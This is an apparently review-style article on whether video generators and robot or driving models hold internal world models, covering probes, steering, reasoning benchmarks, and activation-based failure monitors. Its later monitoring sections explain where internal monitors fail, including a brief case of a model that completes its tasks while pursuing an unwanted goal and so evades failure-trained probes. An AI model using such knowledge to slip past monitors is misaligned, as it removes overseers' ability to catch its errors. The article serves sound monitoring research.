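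Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads to a given result, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate from the agent's choices. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its success rate is at most a fraction $\delta$ below the best possible, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.24 with goals of 11 steps and 0.07 with goals of 101 steps. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate models. But for a rare event with $P = 0.01$, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so a capable agent could still be badly wrong about rare events.

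Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not learn a world model. Their main theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, fixed rules and no hidden information. It also assumes that the agent performs well on every goal in the relevant set, which may be stricter than necessary. In a test world with 20 states, their agents failed completely at some goals, yet the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Real agents don't perform equally well on all tasks, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives guarantees for one transition at a time.

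The theorem is about the information in an agent's choices, not in its activations. It doesn't show that the agent plans with this information, or that anyone could find and edit it inside the network. An agent could contain a complete world model in this sense and still fail to respond to steering, as the Rayworld networks did.

### Do good models converge?

If there is one best way to represent the world, different networks should become more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They propose three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

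In a related argument, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* that a network may learn causes because they are more compact than surface statistics. They used the attention patterns of networks trained on real Othello and chess games to infer which moves had made later ones possible. On random games, the networks were more likely to choose a legal move when these patterns implied a clear causal structure. This is a correlation, and an unusual sequence of moves could disrupt both the attention patterns and the choice of move. The result also depends on treating attention as a simple linear model of causes.

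Huh and colleagues measured convergence by comparing which inputs different networks represent as similar. For each captioned picture, they found the picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many the two lists shared. The overlap grew as the models improved, but reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their mathematical argument also assumes that no observation loses information about the world, which is false for any camera because objects hide one another.

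The evidence for convergence has since weakened. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth, even for unrelated representations. Correcting for this removed most of the convergence in overall structure, although inputs that were neighbours in one network still tended to be neighbours in others. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similar internal structures aren't enough to show that networks represent reality.

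In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks that predict how a simulated scene will change after an action develop similar internal representations. The predictors had the same design but received images processed by different frozen encoders. Over ten rounds of training, predictors with three types of transformer encoder mostly became more alike internally, but a predictor with a convolutional encoder, ResNet, did not converge with them. Poor performance doesn't fully explain this, because the ResNet version solved 76% of one maze task, slightly more than some of the versions that converged. Longer training didn't steadily increase the similarity.

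Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters to connect them. In the maze, the best combination solved 90% of tasks, while both original models solved 100%. In a harder task, combinations solved between 0% and 64%. Some predictors therefore share usable information, but the adapters are nonlinear networks and may do part of the translation. They did not test whether the shared structure corresponds to object positions. Several networks trained on Rayworld could all learn to shift frames, and would then share structure without having a steerable map of the discs.

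### What the theories predict for real video

If networks keep only what prediction requires, a video generator should represent the parts of a scene that affect the frames it may have to produce. The mass of a ball that nothing ever touches does not affect the video, so the generator need not represent it. The back of a building matters only if the camera might go there. Interactive simulators, in which a user chooses the next camera movement, should therefore have more steerable representations of space than generators trained on clips with fixed camera paths. Given the Rayworld test, this advantage may disappear if the simulator can reread all its earlier frames. Researchers could check this by training two generators on the same clips and forcing only one to summarise the scene before it receives the camera's next movement.

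Most current video generators remove noise from all the frames of a clip together, so they don't need a summary of the scene at any one moment. An edit at a single frame should have little lasting effect, since the other frames would still contain the old path. The edit that reversed rolling balls is consistent with this, as it needed a vector for every position in the clip.

The belief-state argument applies more directly to generators that produce video frame by frame. When a ball rolls behind a screen, such a generator should track where it might be, even while the ball has no effect on the next frame. If the ball could come out on either side, the activations should encode the probability of each. But real generators are far from optimal predictors, and the theory doesn't determine what a network with limited capacity will leave out. Small objects and brief collisions are likely candidates,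 because they contribute little to the training objective.

The theorem about agents does not apply to a generator that only reproduces video, because such a generator has no goals. A robot controlled through a camera comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions, but the camera shows only part of the scene, and the theorem assumes that nothing is hidden.

If the convergence hypothesis is right, generators from different developers should become more alike as they improve. A steering direction found in one should then work in another after a simple mapping between their activations. Researchers could test this by transferring a steering direction that controls which way a ball rolls between Wan and CogVideoX. Success would show that the two generators encode motion in compatible ways, but both might still encode it as a rough picture of the ball's path.

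## What do these findings say about future capabilities?

A model's output shows only how it responds to the prompts people have tried. If its activations contain information that the output doesn't reflect, they might give early warning of skills that the model or its successor will soon have. But a network can also hold information it never uses, so a forecaster needs to know how often information that can be read from the activations develops into a skill, and how much extra training this takes.

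### Skills that need little extra training

Huang and colleagues, whose small transformer probe recovered 3D layout from several video generators, also tested whether this information helps to build a dedicated 3D model. They used VGGT, a network that reconstructs a scene in 3D from several pictures, normally using features from the image encoder DINO. They trained one VGGT from scratch with DINO features and another with frozen activations from the video generator Wan2.1-14B. The training data consisted of only about 10,000 videos of single objects and 5,400 of larger scenes.

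| Measurement | VGGT with DINO | VGGT with frozen Wan | Earlier small probe on Wan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in point positions, objects | 0.476 | 0.289 | 0.284 |
| Error in point positions, scenes | 2.751 | 1.034 | 1.051 |
| Camera score, objects (higher is better) | 0.565 | 0.718 | 0.736 |
| Camera score, scenes (higher is better) | 0.363 | 0.686 | 0.660 |

Using Wan's activations cut the position error by 39% on objects and 62% on scenes. A full VGGT was hardly better than the four-block probe, which suggests that Wan had already computed most of the 3D structure. The comparison doesn't show that learning to generate video caused the improvement, since Wan was also trained on far more video and combines information across frames. Wan's advantage may shrink with more 3D data, which Huang and colleagues didn't have the resources to test.

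An evaluation based only on outputs would miss a skill that shows up only in a model's activations. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Veo 3 to turn a photograph into a depth map, and it could do little more than colour the foreground and background differently. Yet King and colleagues later read depth fairly accurately from Veo 3's frozen activations. Someone with access to those activations and enough labelled scenes could build a good depth estimator from the model.

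A model can also have a skill before it responds to requests for it. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) followed small generative models through training and tested them on combinations of properties that the training data lacked. Ordinary prompts failed at first, but after about 6,000 training steps, adding or subtracting the vector for a concept such as "blue" produced the right output, much earlier than prompting did. Replacing the part of an earlier version that reads the prompt with the same part from the finished model worked from about the same point. The models had apparently learned to generate the combinations before they learned to interpret the prompts.

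*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes optimising the prompt automatically, using the same kind of method that trains the network. Evaluators could also report how many labelled examples a skill requires, instead of only whether it appears. 3D reconstruction with Wan requires at most several thousand videos.

### What Veo 3 did without special training

The depth map was one of many tests. Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction for each of 62 tasks, and counted how many of 12 attempts succeeded. These are some of the results:

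| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 100% |
| Show two robot hands opening a jar | 100% |
| Outline the edges in a photograph | 92% |
| Complete a Sudoku of 4 by 4 squares | 67% |
| Drive a robot to a marked area | 58% |
| Show objects falling on the Moon | 50% |
| Guide a mouse through a maze | 17% |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 8% |

The rates depend heavily on what counts as success. A person used a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium in 92% of videos, but did so without passing through the glass in only 8%. Veo 3 also failed to tie two ropes together, and it showed a falling glass that landed unbroken and then tipped upright on its own.

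Nobody trained Veo 3 specifically for these tasks, but its training videos may have included solved mazes or puzzles. A language model also rewrites each instruction before Veo 3 receives it, and that model probably solved the Sudoku. For mazes, robot navigation and symmetry, Wiedemer and colleagues found that a language model couldn't reliably solve the task from the picture alone.

On mazes of 5 by 5 cells, Veo 3 found a valid path for 78% of mazes in at least one of ten attempts. Veo 2, announced about half a year earlier, managed 14%. A single attempt is much less reliable. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

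$$1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

which equals 0.78 when $p$ is about 0.14. The average would be higher if some mazes are easier than others, but the 78% figure still says little about how often Veo 3 gets a maze right the first time.

Veo 3's success rate also depends on how the prompt is worded, ranging from 4% to 68% across ten versions of an instruction to mirror a random pattern. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound on what the model can do. That is reasonable for judging whether it has an ability at all, but scoring the best of ten attempts overstates its practical reliability, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt is best.

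Examples in the prompt can reveal more. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, invented a rule for changing the red, green and blue values of each pixel, so that a model could not know it from training:

$$r' = 255 - b, \qquad g' = g, \qquad b' = (r + 128) \bmod 256$$

Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 had to apply a rule that changes a picture's pixel values, for example from (200, 50, 30) to (225, 50, 72). When the prompt only stated the rule in words, the model did no better than leaving the picture unchanged. Adding one example, made up of an original picture and its transformed version, lowered the error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts, and four examples lowered it further in 28. However, a transformed picture without its original helped nearly as much, so the model may have been copying the look of the result more than working out the rule.

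Examples also greatly reduced errors in surface normals, which Veo 3 had coloured inconsistently. They helped less with depth and hardly at all on a set of 50 visual reasoning tasks. Some failures in output-only tests therefore result from ambiguity about the requested format, but others remain after the format is clear.

### Do video models reason?

Wiedemer and colleagues compare a generator's successive frames to the steps a language model writes out as it works through a problem. On this view, a generator would solve a maze by drawing one move and continuing from there. But *Memento* (2026) points out that most current generators finish all their frames at the same time.

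Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, argue that the reasoning happens across denoising steps instead. They decoded the model's estimate of the finished video at each step and often saw several routes through a maze before all but one faded. Competing solutions appeared in 72% of 200 examples.

Replacing every frame with noise at one denoising step lowered the score of VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan 2.2 with extra training on visual reasoning tasks, from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step lowered it much less. The comparison is uneven, though, because the first edit erases the whole video at that step, while the second leaves the other frames intact.

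Wang and colleagues describe cases in which the model corrected a mistake during denoising. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in four open generators. Between any two of the denoising steps compared, a wrong solution became a right one in less than 1% of cases, while up to a quarter changed from one wrong solution to another. This count is better evidence than selected examples, although generators with extra training in reasoning may correct themselves more often. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) found that generators settle on a route through a maze within the first few steps. Current generators therefore seem to choose early among a few candidate solutions and do little checking afterwards.

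This is a serious limitation when each step depends on the previous one, as in adding a column of numbers. VBVR-Wan2.2 scored 0.685 on Wang and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 0.546 for Sora 2 and 0.974 for humans, but it solved only 11.3% of the multi-step tasks in *ViDecide* (2026). In that study, training a generator to produce one frame at a time worked better than the alternatives on every benchmark, and reached 77.9% on one puzzle. *Memento* instead links several short generations, so that each has to cover only one step. *Thinking in Frames* (2026) found that longer videos also helped with complex paths.

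In tasks with many steps, small improvements in each step can greatly raise the overall success rate. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A skill could therefore seem to appear suddenly even if the underlying improvement was gradual.

Extra training is less helpful on unfamiliar kinds of task. VBVR-Wan2.2 and two similar models learned from a million synthetic examples, mostly in an abstract style. He and colleagues tested them on realistic pictures and grouped the tasks by how closely their structure matched the training tasks. These are the scores out of 100 for Wan 2.2:

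| Structure of the task | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 15.3 | 55.8 |
| Partly the same | 17.8 | 34.9 |
| Different | 29.2 | 35.4 |

If the training had mainly unlocked a general ability to reason, the results in the last row should have improved more. The two other generators gained less, and one got worse on tasks with a different structure.

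He and colleagues also wrote the full solution into some prompts, but this helped only somewhat. Many failures therefore happen when generators try to carry out a solution, rather than when they try to find one. The best generator tested, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 on the whole benchmark. This score is hard to interpret on its own because the benchmark includes only tasks that some generators solved and others failed in a preliminary test.

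A convincing video is also a poor sign of a correct solution. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), the older generator Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for visual quality but 1.6% for reasoning. A video that reaches the correct answer can still show faulty steps. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes tests in which final answers improved while the frames leading to them stayed inconsistent.

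### Do larger models have better representations?

Huang and colleagues compared two sizes of generator in each of two families, using the error in the 3D positions recovered by their probe:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.0468 (1.3 billion parameters) | 0.0360 (14 billion) | −23% |
| CogVideoX | 0.0576 (2 billion parameters) | 0.0590 (5 billion) | +2% |

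Wan's larger model has about 11 times as many parameters as the smaller one and was also trained on additional high-quality video, so either difference could explain the improvement. CogVideoX's larger model is only 2.5 times the size of its smaller one, so its result doesn't rule out a benefit from size. Huang and colleagues knew of no open generator with versions that differ only in the amount of training data.

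Esmati and colleagues probed Wan-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B for physical plausibility, and the smallest model, Wan, gave the clearest signal. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the smallest of three models would come first a third of the time even if size had no effect. The other two models have the same nominal size, and all three differ in architecture. A wider network can also score worse because its activations contain more numbers, so a linear probe has more weights to fit from the same clips and overfits more easily.

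To establish a trend, researchers would have to train one model design at several sizes on the same videos. Kang and colleagues did something close to this with simple animations, and found that larger models made smaller errors within the training range but not reliably outside it. They measured outputs, so there is still no comparable experiment on internal representations. The causal-state hypothesis also gives no reason to expect further improvement once predictions are nearly perfect.

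### Simulators for people and robots

The newest learned simulators let people explore a generated world for several minutes. *LongWM-Bench* (2026) lists Genie 3 and LingBot-World among them. Most existing tests cover about 60 seconds or less, so they don't show whether a room still looks the same when a user returns to it much later. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) tests several such systems, including Alibaba's Happy Oyster and Ant Group's LingBot-World 2.0, but it appeared before Genie 4.

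Robotics offers more informative measurements. A robot policy is a program that turns camera images into movements. Testing one on real robots is slow, so researchers have a video model predict what the camera would see and judge from the video whether the robot succeeded. *RoboWorld* (2026) ranked eight policies this way, and the order closely matched a leaderboard from real robots. The whole test took 100 GPU-hours on H100 chips.

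In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a video model's predicted success rates for six policies correlated at 0.983 with their real success rates. The model received the sequence of actions for each attempt. If those actions came from the real robot, they may have revealed part of the outcome, since a robot that drops an object moves differently afterwards. *RoboWorld* avoids this problem because its policies respond to the generated images.

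Predictions about single attempts are less reliable. With the best simulator in *WorldLine* (2026), the verdict on whether an attempt succeeded was right 74% of the time. Such a simulator could still rank policies correctly. Suppose that the verdict is right 74% of the time for successes and failures alike. A policy with a true success rate of $p$ then appears to succeed at a rate of

$$0.74p + 0.26(1-p) = 0.26 + 0.48p$$

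Policies that actually succeed 20% and 80% of the time appear to succeed 36% and 64% of the time in simulation. The ranking is right and the correlation is perfect, but each success rate is off by 16 percentage points. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a simulator is accurate enough to certify that a robot is safe or reliable.

In practice, the errors are also biased toward success. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier video models often turned failed grasps into successes. A line fitted to their predictions assigns an 8.7% success rate to a policy that never succeeds. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than real robots. *WorldSimProbe* (2026) accordingly requires a faithful simulator to move the robot as commanded and to have objects respond only to that movement.

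Video models can also help a robot choose its actions. In *CLAP* (2026), several policies generated candidate movements for a real robot arm, and a planner used a video model to choose among them. The planner's success rates matched or exceeded those of the original policies on all five tasks, which included folding a towel. But each policy had only 20 trials per task. For a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so chance could account for small improvements.

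These robot results are good evidence that learned simulators already have practical uses, whether or not they contain an internal world model.

### What a forecaster can infer

If a probe beats its control baselines, someone with access to the activations could probably build a useful estimator of the probed property from relatively few labelled examples. The generator's own videos may not improve, however. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that a decodable state isn't enough for physically consistent video.

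A successful intervention justifies a forecast that developers may be able to control the property by steering, at least in similar scenes. But the forecast should cover only as much time as the test did. The edits to the two drifting discs, for instance, lasted only one frame, whereas robot planning requires changes that persist.

Success outside the training distribution is the best reason to expect a skill to work in new situations, but only in situations that differ from the training data in a similar way. Wan's success with pendulums of new lengths is a reason to expect it to handle other lengths after the same fine-tuning, but little reason to expect it to generate correct collisions. The prediction about other lengths would be stronger if editing the model's internal representation of length also changed the generated swing by the right amount.

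We should expect more from video generators as simulators if an edit to a ball's speed changes its whole later path, even in scenes unlike those used to find the edit. The same is true if larger models of the same design, trained on the same videos, are steadily more editable, or if training on one kind of puzzle starts to help just as much with others. We should expect less if larger generators keep failing as tasks require more steps that depend on earlier ones, even when the prompt gives the solution and examples make the format clear.

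## Can internal representations be used to monitor video and sensor models?

A monitor has to judge a single run while it is under way, rather than forecast what a model will be able to do. People often monitor language models by checking the reasoning they write out before answering. Video generators, driving systems and robots usually output only frames, planned paths or motor commands. By the time these look wrong, a robot may already have dropped what it was carrying. The model's activations are one of the few places where a warning could appear earlier.

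### How to build a monitor

*SAFE* (2025) applies the usual monitoring method to *vision-language-action models*, which receive camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands for a robot.

1. Choose the property. Here it is whether the attempt will end in failure.
2. Collect labelled cases. On a real robot arm, the researchers recorded 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each of 13 tasks. They labelled only the outcome, not the moment when things went wrong.
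3. Fit the probe. A network with one or two layers reads the model's last-layer activations and gives a failure score at every step.
4. Set a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm.
5. Test under changed conditions. The researchers held back three of the 13 tasks and tested the probe on those.

The fourth step often relies on *conformal prediction*, a way to limit false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. In its simplest form, the researcher takes $n$ successful attempts that played no part in the fitting, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

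$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 successful attempts and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new successful attempt will exceed it at most 5% of the time if it takes place under the same conditions as those 99.

A common measure of a monitor's performance is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. In simulation, one version of SAFE averaged 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.77 on new ones, and it added less than a millisecond to each step. But the researchers set the threshold on familiar tasks, so the limit on false alarms doesn't strictly apply to new ones.

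### Discarding implausible videos early

False alarms matter least when acting on them does little harm. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, used a probe to choose among unfinished videos, where a false alarm only means discarding a good candidate. They trained it on the activations of a frozen generator, using videos that people had rated for physical common sense. Its AUC was 0.66 to 0.68, depending on the generator.

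For each caption, the program starts four videos from different noise. After 20 of the 50 denoising steps it drops the two with the lowest scores, and after 30 it drops one more. The number of times the network has to run falls from $4 \times 50 = 200$ to

$$4 \times 20 + 2 \times 10 + 1 \times 20 = 120$$

On CogVideoX-2B, this took 490 seconds instead of 778. The videos scored 0.515 on a physics benchmark, the same as when the program finished all four and used the probe to pick one.

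The improvement in physics is small, however. Choosing at random scored 0.490, so the probe added only 0.025. Tang and colleagues credit much of the gap between their result and a single video's score of 0.370 to making several candidates. That can't be right, because a random pick from four videos is no better on average than a single video. The benchmark's makers published the 0.370 figure, so a difference in set-up is a likelier explanation. On CogVideoX-5B, early selection raised the score only from 0.363 to 0.365.

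The probe helped CogVideoX-5B much more when the researchers also used it to steer each unfinished video towards a higher plausibility score. This raised the benchmark score to 0.496, but the same method did not improve Wan 2.1's score. Steering can raise the probe's score by exploiting its errors without improving the video, so they steered only at noise levels the probe had been trained on. The probes also transfer poorly between video generators. When Tang and colleagues trained a probe on one generator's videos and tested it on another's, the average AUC was 0.538, barely above chance.

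*Proprio* (2026) needs no labels because it uses the generator's denoising error as the score. This score ranked a real video above the generator's implausible version in 82.2% of pairs. Real and generated videos differ in many ways besides physics, so the figure may overstate how well the score detects physical mistakes.

### Steering away from unsafe content

A developer can steer a generator towards a safer video instead of discarding an unsafe one. In *Pulling The REINS*, Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026) generated videos from risky prompts with each of nine open models, labelled the videos with a safety classifier, and found the direction in the activations that best separated safe videos from unsafe ones. They then added this direction at every position in one middle layer during the early denoising steps.

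Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, adjust the strength of the push as they go. They compress the activations, up to 88 million numbers, to a few dozen, $z$, and measure how strongly a concept is present along its direction $v$. The correction is

$$u = (\beta^* - v \cdot z)\,K v$$

where $\beta^*$ is the target level and $K$ a matrix computed in advance from how changes spread through later layers. If the reading is already on target, the correction is zero. In the main experiments, they apply it to the text representation that guides the video.

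| Method and test | Unsafe videos before | Unsafe videos after |
|---|---|---|
| REINS, nine generators, SafeSora prompts | 49% | 26% |
| REINS, nine generators, SafeWatch prompts | 75% | 54% |
| Optimal control, Wan 2.1 | 36.9% | 14.6% |
| Optimal control, HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 31.5% | 12.2% |

The rows come from different prompts and classifiers, so they don't show which method is better. Both methods reduce the number of unsafe videos, but many remain. Hong and colleagues recommend combining their method with prompt filtering or checks on the finished video.

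Both also have side effects. On SafeSora, an automatic judge rated the picture quality of REINS videos above that of unsteered ones in 39% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. For the three generators that animate a picture, the share was 12 to 20%. Hong and colleagues' method changed the content of Wan's videos more than three rival methods did, though removing harmful content requires some change.

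A safety score alone can be misleading. When Kundu and colleagues steered late layers, the generator stopped producing coherent videos, so every output counted as safe. Safety was easiest to read in the late layers, but steering worked best in layers about halfway through the model. Esmati and colleagues found a similar mismatch between readable and influential layers.

In *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found that linear steering also often made images worse when the prompt was harmless. They therefore steer only when the activations fall in an unsafe region, so the system again depends on a detector.

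### A robot study in full

SAFE's alarm doesn't indicate what went wrong. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, the model may have located the bowl incorrectly or started closing the gripper too soon. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish such cases in three vision-language-action models: OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$.

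They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, as MacMillan and Ouellette did with GraphCast. They then tried to name each feature from a fixed list of states, such as "bowl grasped", and decisions, such as "gripper about to close". They accepted a name only if it was correct at least 90% of the time the feature was active, including in attempts not used to choose it. On OpenVLA, none of the neurons, random directions or features from an untrained copy of the model met this standard.

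To test whether OpenVLA uses these features, the researchers held one at a high value while the simulated robot moved. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, the share of steps in the feature's direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random features had little effect. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the features had the opposite effect. Raising the feature for one direction reduced movement in that direction from 36% of steps to 6%. The feature could still serve as a warning, but using it to correct the robot would make the error worse.

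The monitor records whether each named feature is active, how much of the recent past it has been active, and how often it switches on and off. A weighted sum of these numbers gives the failure score, and the alarm sounds when the score stays high for three frames. These are the AUCs, compared with a monitor that reads all the activations:

| Model and setting | All activations | Named features |
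|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation, three sets of tasks | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, simulation | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulation, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulation, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

In simulation with $\pi_{0.5}$, the named features detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. The typical alarm came ten steps after the failure began, so it could limit the damage but not prevent the first mistake. LingBot-VLA's scores are low partly because the researchers used only the opening frames. They did this because its failed attempts always ran to the time limit, so a monitor could have detected them by their length.

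On the real robot, neither of the monitors in the table was clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, because an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. Another version of the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures on the stove task, typically two seconds before the operator intervened, and raised one false alarm. This is encouraging, but 11 failures is a very small sample.

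The explanations were much less reliable than the alarms. A language model turned the record of active features into a short diagnosis, which was right about the type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and 3 of 8 on the stove. Ahmed and colleagues think the list of concepts was too coarse. They also didn't compare their monitor with one that reads only the robot's commands, so the study doesn't show that detecting these failures requires the activations.

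### Do the activations add anything?

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the team that probed video generators for 3D layout) made that comparison with SAFE. Many robot models predict a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and then predict again. ActProbe measures how much consecutive predictions differ for the same moments and how large the commanded movements are. It also receives the task description and the elapsed time, but no activations.

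During the first quarter of attempts at new tasks, ActProbe averaged an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the better version of SAFE. On familiar tasks, a SAFE-type probe did better in two of five settings. This fits the team's explanation that activations mix the robot's behaviour with the scene's appearance, so a probe can learn features of the training tasks that don't carry over to new ones.

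Evidence from driving is mixed. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, probed three driving networks in a simulator for signs that the car would crash, break a traffic rule or leave its route within two seconds. The probe's AUC was 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.72 to 0.81 for a simple check on how steady the car's recent plans and controls were. With false alarms in 5% of safe frames, the probe caught between 50% and 73% of failures. But the researchers had chosen the alarm threshold on the test routes. When they fixed it beforehand, the simple check caught 60% of failures on one network and the probe 44%, though the probe still caught more on the other two.

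Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether activations improve a good monitor that doesn't use them. For VAD, one of the networks that Liang and colleagues used, a probe predicted large errors in the planned path with an AUC of 0.868. A monitor that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding the activations to this monitor brought no statistically clear improvement, even for failures that depend on information it didn't receive, such as passing too close to another road user. In a second network, which maps lanes from camera images, the output also predicted errors better than the activations did (0.825 against 0.780).

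This is the most serious objection to internal monitors so far. A probe's AUC of 0.87 is less impressive when a simpler method does better. Liang and colleagues mainly compared against hand-designed scores, whereas Advani and colleagues trained a network on the outputs, a harder baseline to beat. But they tested only two networks and particular summaries of the activations, so other internal information may still help.

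### Rare failures and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. For example, suppose a detector catches 81% of bad clips and correctly passes 81% of good ones, roughly the average accuracy of Esmati and colleagues' probes on Wan. If one clip in 1,000 is bad, a million clips contain 1,000 bad ones, of which the detector catches 810. It also flags 19% of the 999,000 good clips, or 189,810, so only about one alarm in 235 is real.

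In general, if a share $p$ of cases is bad, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\text{detection rate} \times p}{\text{detection rate} \times p + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1-p)}$$

The same formula applies to the much better monitor on the simulated $\pi_{0.5}$:

| Share of cases that are bad | Real alarms, 81% detection and 19% false alarms | Real alarms, 99% detection and 3% false alarms |
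|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 1% | 4% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% |

Ahmed and colleagues moved objects so that $\pi_{0.5}$ would fail in 30% of attempts. This gave them enough failures to study, but a robot in a factory should fail far less often. If it failed once in 1,000 attempts, about 30 of every 31 alarms would be false.

Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Discarding an unfinished video wastes some computing time, and pausing a robot arm delays it by a few seconds, but braking hard on a motorway can cause a crash. Checking every alarm with a second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. With two independent 81% detectors, one alarm in 56 would be real instead of one in 235. Two probes on the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

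### When conditions change

A probe can be used for warnings even if the model doesn't use the information it reads, as long as the reading continues to correlate with failure. That correlation can break in a new scene. If a probe preserves the ranking of values but not their scale, as Kneifl and colleagues' speed probes did, the AUC will barely change, but a fixed threshold could miss most failures or trigger constant alarms. A monitor would also have to locate the object itself, whereas their best probes got its position from the simulator.

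Named features can also change when researchers retrain the sparse autoencoder, as happened with the feature that best matched cyclones in GraphCast. Ahmed and colleagues found more stability in OpenVLA, where two training runs shared 81 to 83% of named features. Any update to the robot model itself would still require a new test.

Whether the model uses the information matters when someone wants to correct the failure. If a state can be read but not edited, as in some of Brodjian and colleagues' simulated worlds, a monitor could stop the system but not correct its error.

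Most of these probes also need examples of failure to train on. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids this by measuring how far the activations are from those in the training data, and combines this with a check for inconsistent movements. But *SAFE* points out that a new task can also be unusual without being a failure. And if a model completed its tasks while pursuing an unwanted goal, there would be no failed attempts to train a probe on.

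### Checks from outside the model

A monitor can also use a second model that observes the same scene. *Foresight* (2026) predicts how the scene should change after the robot's actions and detects failures from these predictions, without access to the robot model's activations. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) trains a predictor only on normal runs of a real two-armed robot and uses the predictor's uncertainty as a warning. These monitors work with closed models, but *Foresight* notes that a large predictor may be too slow for fast movements.

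A program can check a car's planned path against the predicted movements of other road users and stop the car if they conflict. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that this works only if those predictions are accurate. Checking a plan in a learned simulator has a similar weakness, because these simulators are biased towards success.

Sensors are often a better source than activations for simple facts. To label their real-robot data, Ahmed and colleagues used the hand's joint sensors, the arm's position and the camera images to determine whether the hand held an object. A monitor could use the same measurements directly. Activations would be most useful where they disagree with the sensors, for example if the model represents a lid as grasped while the hand is empty. That mismatch would explain why the robot carries on, which neither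 source could do alone. Features for holding the lid were briefly active in attempts where the hand never grasped it, but the study doesn't establish whether the model wrongly represented the lid as held or the features were badly named.

### What a monitor would have to show

Before anyone relies on an internal monitor, it should beat the best monitor that uses only inputs, outputs and ordinary sensors on the same runs. Its developers should fix the threshold before the test and report false alarms per hour of normal operation. Failures should be about as rare in the test as they will be in use. The test should also include new tasks, new surroundings and an updated version of the model.

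The alarm must also come early enough to help. *Collision Risk Estimation* tests this by letting alarms trigger braking in a driving simulator. The same experiment can reveal harm from unnecessary braking, which an AUC computed from recorded drives does not measure. If the monitor also attributes a failure to a particular feature, researchers should change that feature and check that the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

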